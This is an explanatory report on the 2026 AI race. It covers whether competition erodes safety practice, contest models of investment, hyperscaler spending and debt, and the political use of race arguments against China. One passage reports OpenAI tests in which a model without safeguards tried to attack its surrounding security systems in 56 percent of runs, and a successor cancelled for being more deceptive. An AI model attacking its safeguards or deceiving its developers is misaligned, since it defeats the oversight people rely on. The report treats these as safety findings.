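Moonshot made a different trade-off in October 2026, when it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. A reader concerned about misuse might find the remaining 48-point rise more important than the 9.5-point cut.

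Still, Moonshot chose to make its model worse at cyberattacks even though it was behind the American developers. This is evidence against the idea that falling behind always makes developers reckless. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, and removing dangerous material beforehand matters more when a developer cannot monitor how people use its model. However, a determined group could train the model further and might restore some of what Moonshot removed. The company may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers and governments at a time when American officials were accusing it of misusing chips and distilling American models. Few ordinary customers buy a model for its skill at cyberattacks, so reducing that skill probably cost Moonshot little revenue.

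### Whether good practice spreads

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can raise standards. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail," and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He adds that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

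This account comes from someone with a large stake in the strategy, and the recruiting story omits which practices and companies were involved. The process can also only work for practices that recruits and customers notice. They can easily find out whether a company publishes risk reports, but not whether it tested a model for six days or six weeks.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not slowed down in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then OpenAI had already lost its head of safety systems and several other senior safety or ethics staff. If Freedman is right, competition for researchers pushed the company toward caution despite the pressure to move quickly to win customers.

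Developers evidently read one another's safety policies and borrow from them. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI said that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

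Governments also encouraged companies to publish such frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean hosts that they would. The frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so a framework published there now is poor evidence of a voluntary race to the top. The laws may be the more important result of the early frameworks, because a company can't drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient.

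Reasons for doing less can spread in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI put its clause about careless rivals under the heading "marginal risk." Ten months later, Anthropic used nearly the same term, "marginal risk analysis," for the argument that its systems add little to the dangers other companies' systems already pose. Anthropic requires its board and its independent trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument, and it must explain the comparison with competitors in its published risk reports. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others, and many small additions can add up to a large risk.

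The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers a D or just below. Most of the companies behind Anthropic had improved since July, as they would in a race to the top. But the index partly rewards disclosure, which companies can improve without making a model any safer, and European rules that were coming into force in the same period may also explain some of the improvement. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

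Tegmark, whose institute ranked Anthropic first, later signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company." The two judgments are compatible, since the best company in a poor field may still be unsafe. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organized the statement in November 2026. The statement's central charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

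The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably do not share one view of what Anthropic should do. Their number shows how much trust the company has lost, but not how its presence has affected the overall risk. Amodei partly concedes the main point, writing that a leading company can raise standards more effectively but that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He thinks the benefit of raising standards outweighs the effect of accelerating the field.

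In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to relying on sincerity. Anthropic was not worried enough to delay its listing, Karpf writes, and its proposals for slowing the industry all happen to benefit Anthropic. Karpf compares the company's plan to host outside evaluators with bank supervision, which works because the government can impose heavy fines. Damage to reputation is a weaker threat, and it did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, although the company must have expected the criticism.

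### What the disclosed figures leave out

Developers publish few numbers about their safety work, and most of those come without a total to compare them to. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring system used roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the models it monitored. That is a substantial amount, but it is not the same as 20 percent of the company's total compute. If the monitored work were a tenth of everything OpenAI ran, monitoring would take only 2 percent of the total. Monitoring would also count as security, so it could not count toward the share that the AI Futures Project has proposed for safety research.

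Figures for safety staff are no clearer. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed. Even an undisputed headcount would be hard to interpret, because companies can move safety work into product teams or automate it. The departures that Axios listed reflect dissatisfaction or good offers from elsewhere, but they don't show how many people remained.

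Testing schedules can also be a misleading guide to safety. In October 2024 Anthropic appeared to relax its schedule by lengthening the maximum interval between full risk assessments from three months to six. The company said the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over more thorough ones. It also required a new assessment whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. The effect on safety depends on what the teams did with the extra time.

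Safety test results would be more informative than inputs if outsiders could produce them. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the security systems around them instead of solving a difficult assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. On September 1 the company called Astra its most aligned model to date, but by the end of the month it had cancelled Astra's successor for being more deceptive. A good result for one model appears to be weak evidence about the next, even when the same people train and test both.

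### Looking for a company without rivals

Nobody can compare OpenAI with a copy of itself that has no rivals, and each of the available substitutes has a different weakness.

OpenAI had a larger lead when it tested GPT-4 in 2022 and early 2023 than when it tested o3 in 2025, and its testing time fell from six months to days. Race models predict a change in this direction. But over the same period OpenAI also automated its tests, gained experience and began updating its models more often, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to competition.

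On August 14, 2026, Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI described its own pause. Axios noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and competing for the same customers. Their different decisions show that competition leaves managers some choice, but not how strong the pressure is, because both companies were under it. Their circumstances also differed, since OpenAI had the more serious recent security failure and believed that it had a more dangerous model.

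Researchers could learn more from how one company reacts when a rival suddenly takes the lead. If the company repeatedly shortened testing in the weeks after a competitor's release, and lengthened it when well ahead, competition would be the most likely cause. To check this, researchers would need to know when each model finished training, when testing began and when the company first planned to release it. Developers rarely publish those dates, and the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra became widely known only because OpenAI abandoned it.

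Anthropic's policy comes closest to the missing comparison between how a developer acts with and without close rivals. The company promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead, but makes no such promise if careless rivals are close behind. The managers, the model and the danger could be the same in both cases, so Anthropic is in effect predicting that competition would make it accept more risk. This prediction deserves some suspicion because it excuses the company, but it is also an admission that events could test. If Anthropic took a clear lead, it would have to slow down or explain why it had not. However, Anthropic would itself judge whether it had such a lead, and would have a commercial reason to decide that it did not.

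## What the race does to investment

Companies that compete for a single prize can together spend most of what it is worth, even if each spends only what makes sense for itself. Economists first studied this with patents, where the first inventor gets exclusive rights and the others get nothing. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) modeled firms that each pay for their research at the start, where paying more makes an early discovery more likely. Each firm counts what it would gain by coming first but ignores what its rivals would lose, so with a fixed number of firms, each invests more than is best for society. Lee and Wilde (1980) restate this result in *Market Structure And Innovation A Reformulation* before changing one of the assumptions.

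In Loury's model, firms pay for research up front, and each spends less when another rival joins. Lee and Wilde found that each spends more if firms instead pay as they go and stop once somebody wins. A data center bought in advance is closer to Loury's case, and chips rented by the month are closer to Lee and Wilde's. Dasgupta and Stiglitz, whose 1980 work Gan also builds on, found that even a single firm might spend the whole value of a patent on research. If the results of research are certain and anyone can enter, the firm has to spend that much to keep a rival from outspending it.

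### Four firms and $3 trillion

The economist Gordon Tullock described a simpler contest in 1980, and Fudenberg and Koh use a version of it in *Racing to Ruin* to divide profits between AI firms. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize is V, a firm spends x and all n firms together spend X, the firm's expected profit is

V·x/X − x

An extra dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so the firm stops spending when V(X − x)/X² = 1. If all the firms spend the same amount, X is nx and

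x = V(n − 1)/n²

With four firms and a prize of $3 trillion, each firm spends about $0.56 trillion. Together they spend $2.25 trillion, or 75 percent of the prize. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth $0.75 trillion, so its expected profit is $0.19 trillion. If one firm cut its spending to $0.4 trillion and the others did not, its expected profit would fall to $0.17 trillion. If all four cut their spending to a tenth, their chances would stay the same and each firm's expected profit would rise to $0.69 trillion.

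Changing the assumptions changes the total a great deal:

| Contest for $3 trillion | Each firm spends | All firms spend | Amount they never recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms, winner takes all | $0.56 trillion | $2.25 trillion | $2.25 trillion |
| Eight firms, winner takes all | $0.33 trillion | $2.63 trillion | $2.63 trillion |
| Four firms, each recovers half its spending | $1.13 trillion | $4.50 trillion | $2.25 trillion |
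| Four firms, winner gets $1.5 trillion and each loser $0.5 trillion | $0.19 trillion | $0.75 trillion | $0.75 trillion |

In the third contest, firms spend more than the prize is worth, but they lose no more than in the first because they can resell half of what they bought. High total spending is therefore poor evidence of waste. In the last contest, the firms compete only for the $1 trillion difference between winning and losing, so they spend a third as much.

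All four contests leave out anything useful the spending produces. In Tullock's contest, a firm without rivals would spend almost nothing because it would win anyway, but a real monopolist would still need data centers to serve its customers.

### What a loser still owns

According to company remarks quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), about 65 percent of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centers, which last seven to 40 years. If Google's models fell behind, it could rent this equipment to whoever was ahead. The equipment would be worth much less if several companies had overbuilt and were also trying to rent theirs out, or if new chips had made the old ones expensive to run.

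Trained models lose their value quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. Between 75 and 86 percent of what developers invest in individual models therefore only replaces value that older models have lost.

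Models may still pay for themselves. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of that year was earning only 8 percent less in dollars. OpenRouter's customers also switch more easily than most. Even among them, models kept their share for longer in some uses, and in translation they did not lose share at all. Developers also use what they have learned in their next models, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that this knowledge loses 40 to 50 percent of its value a year.

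Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the race leads to too little investment if rivals' strategies stay fixed. By their estimate, an improvement that gives buyers $100 of benefit they do not pay for takes about $75 from rival developers. Buyers and rivals together therefore gain about $25, which the developer has no reason to count when deciding how much to invest. Loury reached the opposite result partly by assuming that the winner collects the invention's full value, which leaves no free benefit for customers.

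The estimate depends on a particular model of demand and leaves out accidents. If the same improvement added more than $25 of expected harm to the public, the developer would be investing too much. In practice, rivals also respond to each other, and some of their extra spending may only restore their earlier positions.

### What the companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to spend as much as $828 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, accounts for up to $88 billion of that. The table shows the other four companies' plans and their results for July to September, including free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. The cash flow figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on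 the companies' earnings.

| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

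The four companies spent 84 percent more in the quarter than a year earlier. Not all of the spending was for AI; Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of its total. A European fine and the cost of stocking AI chips for sale reduced Alphabet's cash flow. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares in the quarter, and bought back no stock (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

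Anthropic rents much of its compute, so its costs appear mainly as operating expenses and promises to pay later. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, but its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, turning a profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company mainly blamed compute bought on short contracts, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals.

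Anthropic also recorded $2 billion in noncash charges for matching its employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its profit was 15 percent of revenue, down from 19 percent. Price cuts and discounts, which may reflect competition from cheaper models, reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of the business's performance, since most of it came from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

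Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its stock market listing, so it is counting on much higher revenue to pay for the rest.

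### Customers or fear of rivals

Some executives have said they would rather build too much than too little. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in July 2024 that underinvesting was a far greater risk than overinvesting. He argued that Google could find other uses for spare capacity, but would suffer more from not being at the front. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow to prepare for superintelligence was the greater risk.

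Amazon's reason had more to do with customers. On its October 2026 earnings call, quoted by Fitzgerald, Amazon called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient but was not an option. It expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

The cloud companies' sales support this explanation. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 39 percent at Amazon's cloud business, 48 percent at Microsoft's and 103 percent at Google's. Google's cloud revenue had already grown by 82 percent in the second quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Microsoft spent less than planned only because suppliers delivered some capacity late. Its customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, 73 percent more than a year earlier. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report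 card*, also found strong demand alongside enormous spending.

But some of these customers are frontier developers. In January 2026 Microsoft attributed about 45 percent of its contracted future business to OpenAI. When OpenAI rents chips to keep up with Anthropic, Microsoft records the payment as demand. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments are likewise future revenue for its suppliers. Cloud sales therefore can't show how much companies would spend if they had no rivals.

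Payments from people and businesses that use AI are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the equipment will last for years and also runs Google's search engine, Meta's advertising and thousands of other companies' software. Still, much of the spending depends on customers the companies don't yet have.

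Fear of rivals explains Meta's spending better than Microsoft's. Meta earns its return on AI mainly through better advertising, and says its agent, Muse, needs a lot of compute to run. It expects Muse to become profitable after the agent's running costs fall more than tenfold and its revenue grows. A company without rivals could wait for those costs to fall before serving many users, but Meta may lose them to OpenAI or Google if it waits.

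### What governments add

Treating AI as a national race gives governments a reason to help pay for AI infrastructure or to remove obstacles to building it. In July 2025 a White House executive order told agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centers and to make federal land available for them. The Energy Department picked four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In November 2025 it lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor's owner has agreed to sell the power to Microsoft.

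In August 2025 the American government also agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, by converting grants it had already promised into shares. The immediate purpose was to keep advanced chip production in the United States, which complements the export controls on chips for China. Such stakes could also one day return some of the gains to the public.

China relies more on state investment funds. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion. In January 2025 the state created a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, partly with money from the chip fund. Some provinces also offer cheap electricity to data centers that use Chinese chips.

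The closest American equivalent to the chip fund is the $39 billion that Congress set aside in 2022 for grants to chip factories. Both sums cover several years, and each is less than 6 percent of what the five American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. The two sums leave out American tax breaks and lending by Chinese state banks, so they understate public support in both countries. Still, they suggest that private money pays for most of the race, at least in the United States. Faster permits may matter more to an American company than grants, since it can borrow money but depends on the government for permits.

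In Tullock's contest, a subsidy for every competitor would only make them spend more. If governments paid a fifth of all four firms' costs, total spending would rise from $2.25 trillion to $2.81 trillion. The public would pay the extra $0.56 trillion, and the firms' chances and expected profits would stay the same. A subsidy for one country's firms would improve their chances, which is the usual national argument for it, but the advantage would disappear if the other country matched the subsidy. The public would get more for its money if the extra data centers were useful regardless of who won.

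### Borrowed money

Cloud companies used to pay for construction out of their profits, but now they borrow much of the money. The Bank of England estimates that the largest of them will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be more than twice the previous year's amount and about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate bonds.

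These companies also have debts besides bonds. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, describes "shadow borrowing", in which a cloud company and outside investors set up a separate business that borrows money to build a data center. The cloud company owns a minority of the business and signs a long lease on the data center, and the rent pays off the debt. Most of that debt stays off the cloud company's balance sheet, although the company may have guaranteed some of it. Meta, for example, has committed to invest 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will then pay to lease them.

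The Bank of England estimates the largest cloud companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The companies will pay much of this over many years for equipment and power they can use, and some of the guarantees may never cost them anything, so the figure is not a forecast of losses.

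The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, 2026 called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when a supplier invests in its own customer. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia each own shares in Anthropic and sell it cloud services or chips. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier records $10 billion in sales before anyone outside the two companies has paid for AI. If the developer then fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a large customer.

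The investment may still be sensible if the developer later earns enough from its own customers. But circular financing makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much of the demand is real. The Bank also noted that AI investment has supported global growth, so a sudden stop would hurt people who own no technology shares. 王 reports that S&P, a credit rating agency, expects six of the biggest spenders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. They will therefore depend on lenders and shareholders for several more years.

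### Whether investors make it harder to slow down

Shareholders have recently sold shares in companies they thought were spending too much. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12 percent on October 29, the day after it reported that its cloud revenue had doubled, although weak advertising sales also disappointed investors. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors were worried about AI spending and partly because Intel issued a poor forecast. Some shareholders might therefore welcome a rule that limited every company's spending on the race.

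Lenders and landlords have less reason to welcome a slowdown, because they need the companies to earn enough to pay them. A developer that pauses still owes rent on its data centers. If it pauses alone, it also loses customers quickly, because most of the revenue share an aging model loses goes to rivals' newer models. Large fixed commitments therefore make caution more expensive for a single company, even if its managers and shareholders all want it.

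Developers could more easily afford a slowdown that applied to all of them. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of demand, an AI model loses revenue share in proportion to how fast its rivals improve. If all developers improved half as fast, a model that now loses half its share in 12 weeks would take 24, and developers could spend less on replacing it. The AI Futures Project's proposed limit on research would also leave most of a developer's compute for serving customers. But demand might grow more slowly without better models, and lenders would be at risk if companies had built data centers for customers they didn't get. Chipmakers and builders would also lose business, since Fitzgerald expects Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to spend about a trillion dollars on capital projects in 2027 unless there is some "serious 'pacing'" of the AI market.

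Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors weigh its mission against shareholders' returns. This gives them some protection from lawsuits if they slow down, but a falling share price would still make it more expensive to raise money by selling stock. OpenAI's experience suggests that investors will tolerate at least a short delay. A few weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, it was still close to a new funding deal, although at a lower valuation. A pause of a year or more would test investors much more, because the company would have to keep paying for compute throughout.

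## How governments and companies have used the race argument

Companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centers have good reason to oppose rules that would slow them down, and in Washington they often argue that such rules would let China win. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how this argument helps the largest firms present themselves as too strategically important to fail. The argument may still be correct even though it serves these companies, so judging it requires knowing what they mean by winning and what evidence they have about China.

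### China's 2017 plan and the American response

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage." It aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted China's core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030, up from a target of 150 billion for 2020.

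To reach its goals, China's State Council called for basic research, training, closer cooperation between civilian and military researchers, and new laws to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable." It admitted that China lagged in theory, software and high-end chips. The State Council sought a leading position in an industry and set no single point at which China would have won.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how American companies soon began citing China's ambitions. In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese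 ones.

In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million that year to $1.8 billion in 2024. Two companies that had called for more spending, Palantir and Scale AI, won large contracts. AI also became much more useful to armies in those years, so the larger budget requests and the contracts don't prove that the companies' lobbying worked.

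The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared the following month, some officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage. On that view, anything that slowed China would help the United States get AGI first.

Some people who worried about AI safety also wanted to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on alignment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety. They find little sign of such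 a choice under President Trump. Aschenbrenner went on to start a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers.

### DeepSeek, the Action Plan and several finish lines

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report basic safety information. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with the order without asking whether China would do the same. R1 was probably not the reason for the revocation, since both happened on the same day. On January 21, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

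The White House published its AI Action Plan that July. Burrows, in *Beyond the Space Race*, counts more than 90 federal actions in it. The summary on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page groups them under innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. By then, American officials were using "winning" in several senses, which supported different policies:

| Who | What winning means | What it is used to justify |
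|---|---|---|
| Biden administration officials | Reaching AGI before China | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| The AI Action Plan | Having the largest AI ecosystem and setting the world's standards | Less regulation, faster permits, AI exports to allies, stricter enforcement of chip controls |
| David Sacks | Having the world run on American technology | Selling American chips widely, even to Chinese developers |
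| Pete Hegseth, secretary of defense | Putting AI to military use fastest | Rapid adoption, even if alignment is imperfect |

Some of these policies conflict. A government trying to reach AGI first should keep its best chips away from its rival, but one that wants the world to depend on American technology might sell them, since China would otherwise have more reason to build its own. The Trump administration has tried to do both, promising stricter enforcement of chip controls and then letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

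Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." His remark shows that some of the officials who talked about winning did not have superintelligence in mind. AI's progress in 2026 has made his judgment harder to defend.

The Action Plan used the race to argue for research and testing as well as deregulation. It includes research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. A country that wants to sell its AI everywhere has some reason to make it reliable.

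Companies also used the race to argue for policies they wanted. According to Transformer, OpenAI's comments to the government on the plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. That change would help OpenAI against American publishers even if it did not help the United States compete with China. After the plan came out, the White House collected praise from business in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), including from Box's chief executive, who liked the plan's "clear" mission to win the race by "removing roadblocks."

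In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) presented this as a sharp change of course. *Trump's new AI executive order* (Williams, 2026) noted that the process is voluntary. Trump continued to describe AI as a race after signing the order. In September, he answered calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", without specifying what the winner would gain. A few weeks later, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported his refusal to cooperate with China.

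Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already given a reason for such a refusal when he wrote in the spring that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. If so, winning is itself a safety measure, and cooperating with China on common rules could look dangerous. But an American standard protects people only if it is a good one, and a model built under it could still escape its developer's control. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which did not rule out cooperation. Burrows points to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed two years before the Moon landing.

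### The argument against state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly on the grounds that it targeted the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were.

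The industry then sought to stop state laws altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Arbel and Tokson report that the head of a technology trade group called this moratorium "important in the race against China," and that advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. Senator Cruz, who wanted to beat China by out-innovating it, led the effort in the Senate. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Cruz voted with the majority after a compromise failed. Some Republicans had wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians from AI.

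Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, also voted to remove the ban on state AI laws, though he has said that a country that fell behind China in AI would fall behind in everything else, including military and economic power. Someone who believes this could favor public research money or tighter chip controls instead of the ban. To justify the ban, its supporters also need to show that state laws would slow American developers enough to matter, and that Chinese developers face no similar burden.

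Since August 2023, China has required companies to put many public chatbots through a security assessment and register them with the government. These rules impose costs and delays on Chinese developers, although they are largely about political content and so are a poor guide to how strictly China regulates catastrophic risk.

The American state laws that have passed require fairly little of large companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). At its third-quarter 2026 revenue,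 Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Illinois went further and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 in the first eleven months after California's law took effect. Nobody knows how quickly it would have released them without the law, but any delay was too small to be obvious from outside. Audits could take more time, and companies may reasonably complain if dozens of states set conflicting rules. That complaint doesn't depend on competition with China, and it supports one national standard rather than none.

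Congress has considered such a standard. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal in June, which one safety group criticized for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a September Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws, but would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. At the end of that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to pass either kind of safeguard before the November elections. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) argues that the elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

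Race arguments have failed to stop three large states from regulating frontier developers. But they may have helped weaken the rules, since California's law requires disclosure rather than the testing that SB 1047 would have required. Companies are also still spending money to oppose regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

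### Whether talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, gave an early warning about this language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone can do harm because people who believe they are in a race have less patience for debate about safety and less reason to cooperate. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up their argument and added that a race makes precautions less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality."

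This can happen through politics inside the rival country. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant told Sacks that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance," made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it suggests that race talk could weaken the case for caution in China even if the Chinese government never believed that America would win.

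Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that the race to AGI is really among companies based mostly in the United States. China's 2017 plan shows that Beijing also thought of AI as an international competition, but Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the narrower claim that China is sprinting toward superintelligence to dominate the world.

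A Transformer article lists evidence for this view, but it is based on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources are not independent. China's main AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute. This last point is the most persuasive, because a government could more easily leave a secret goal out of its published plans than hide a huge shift of chips to one project.

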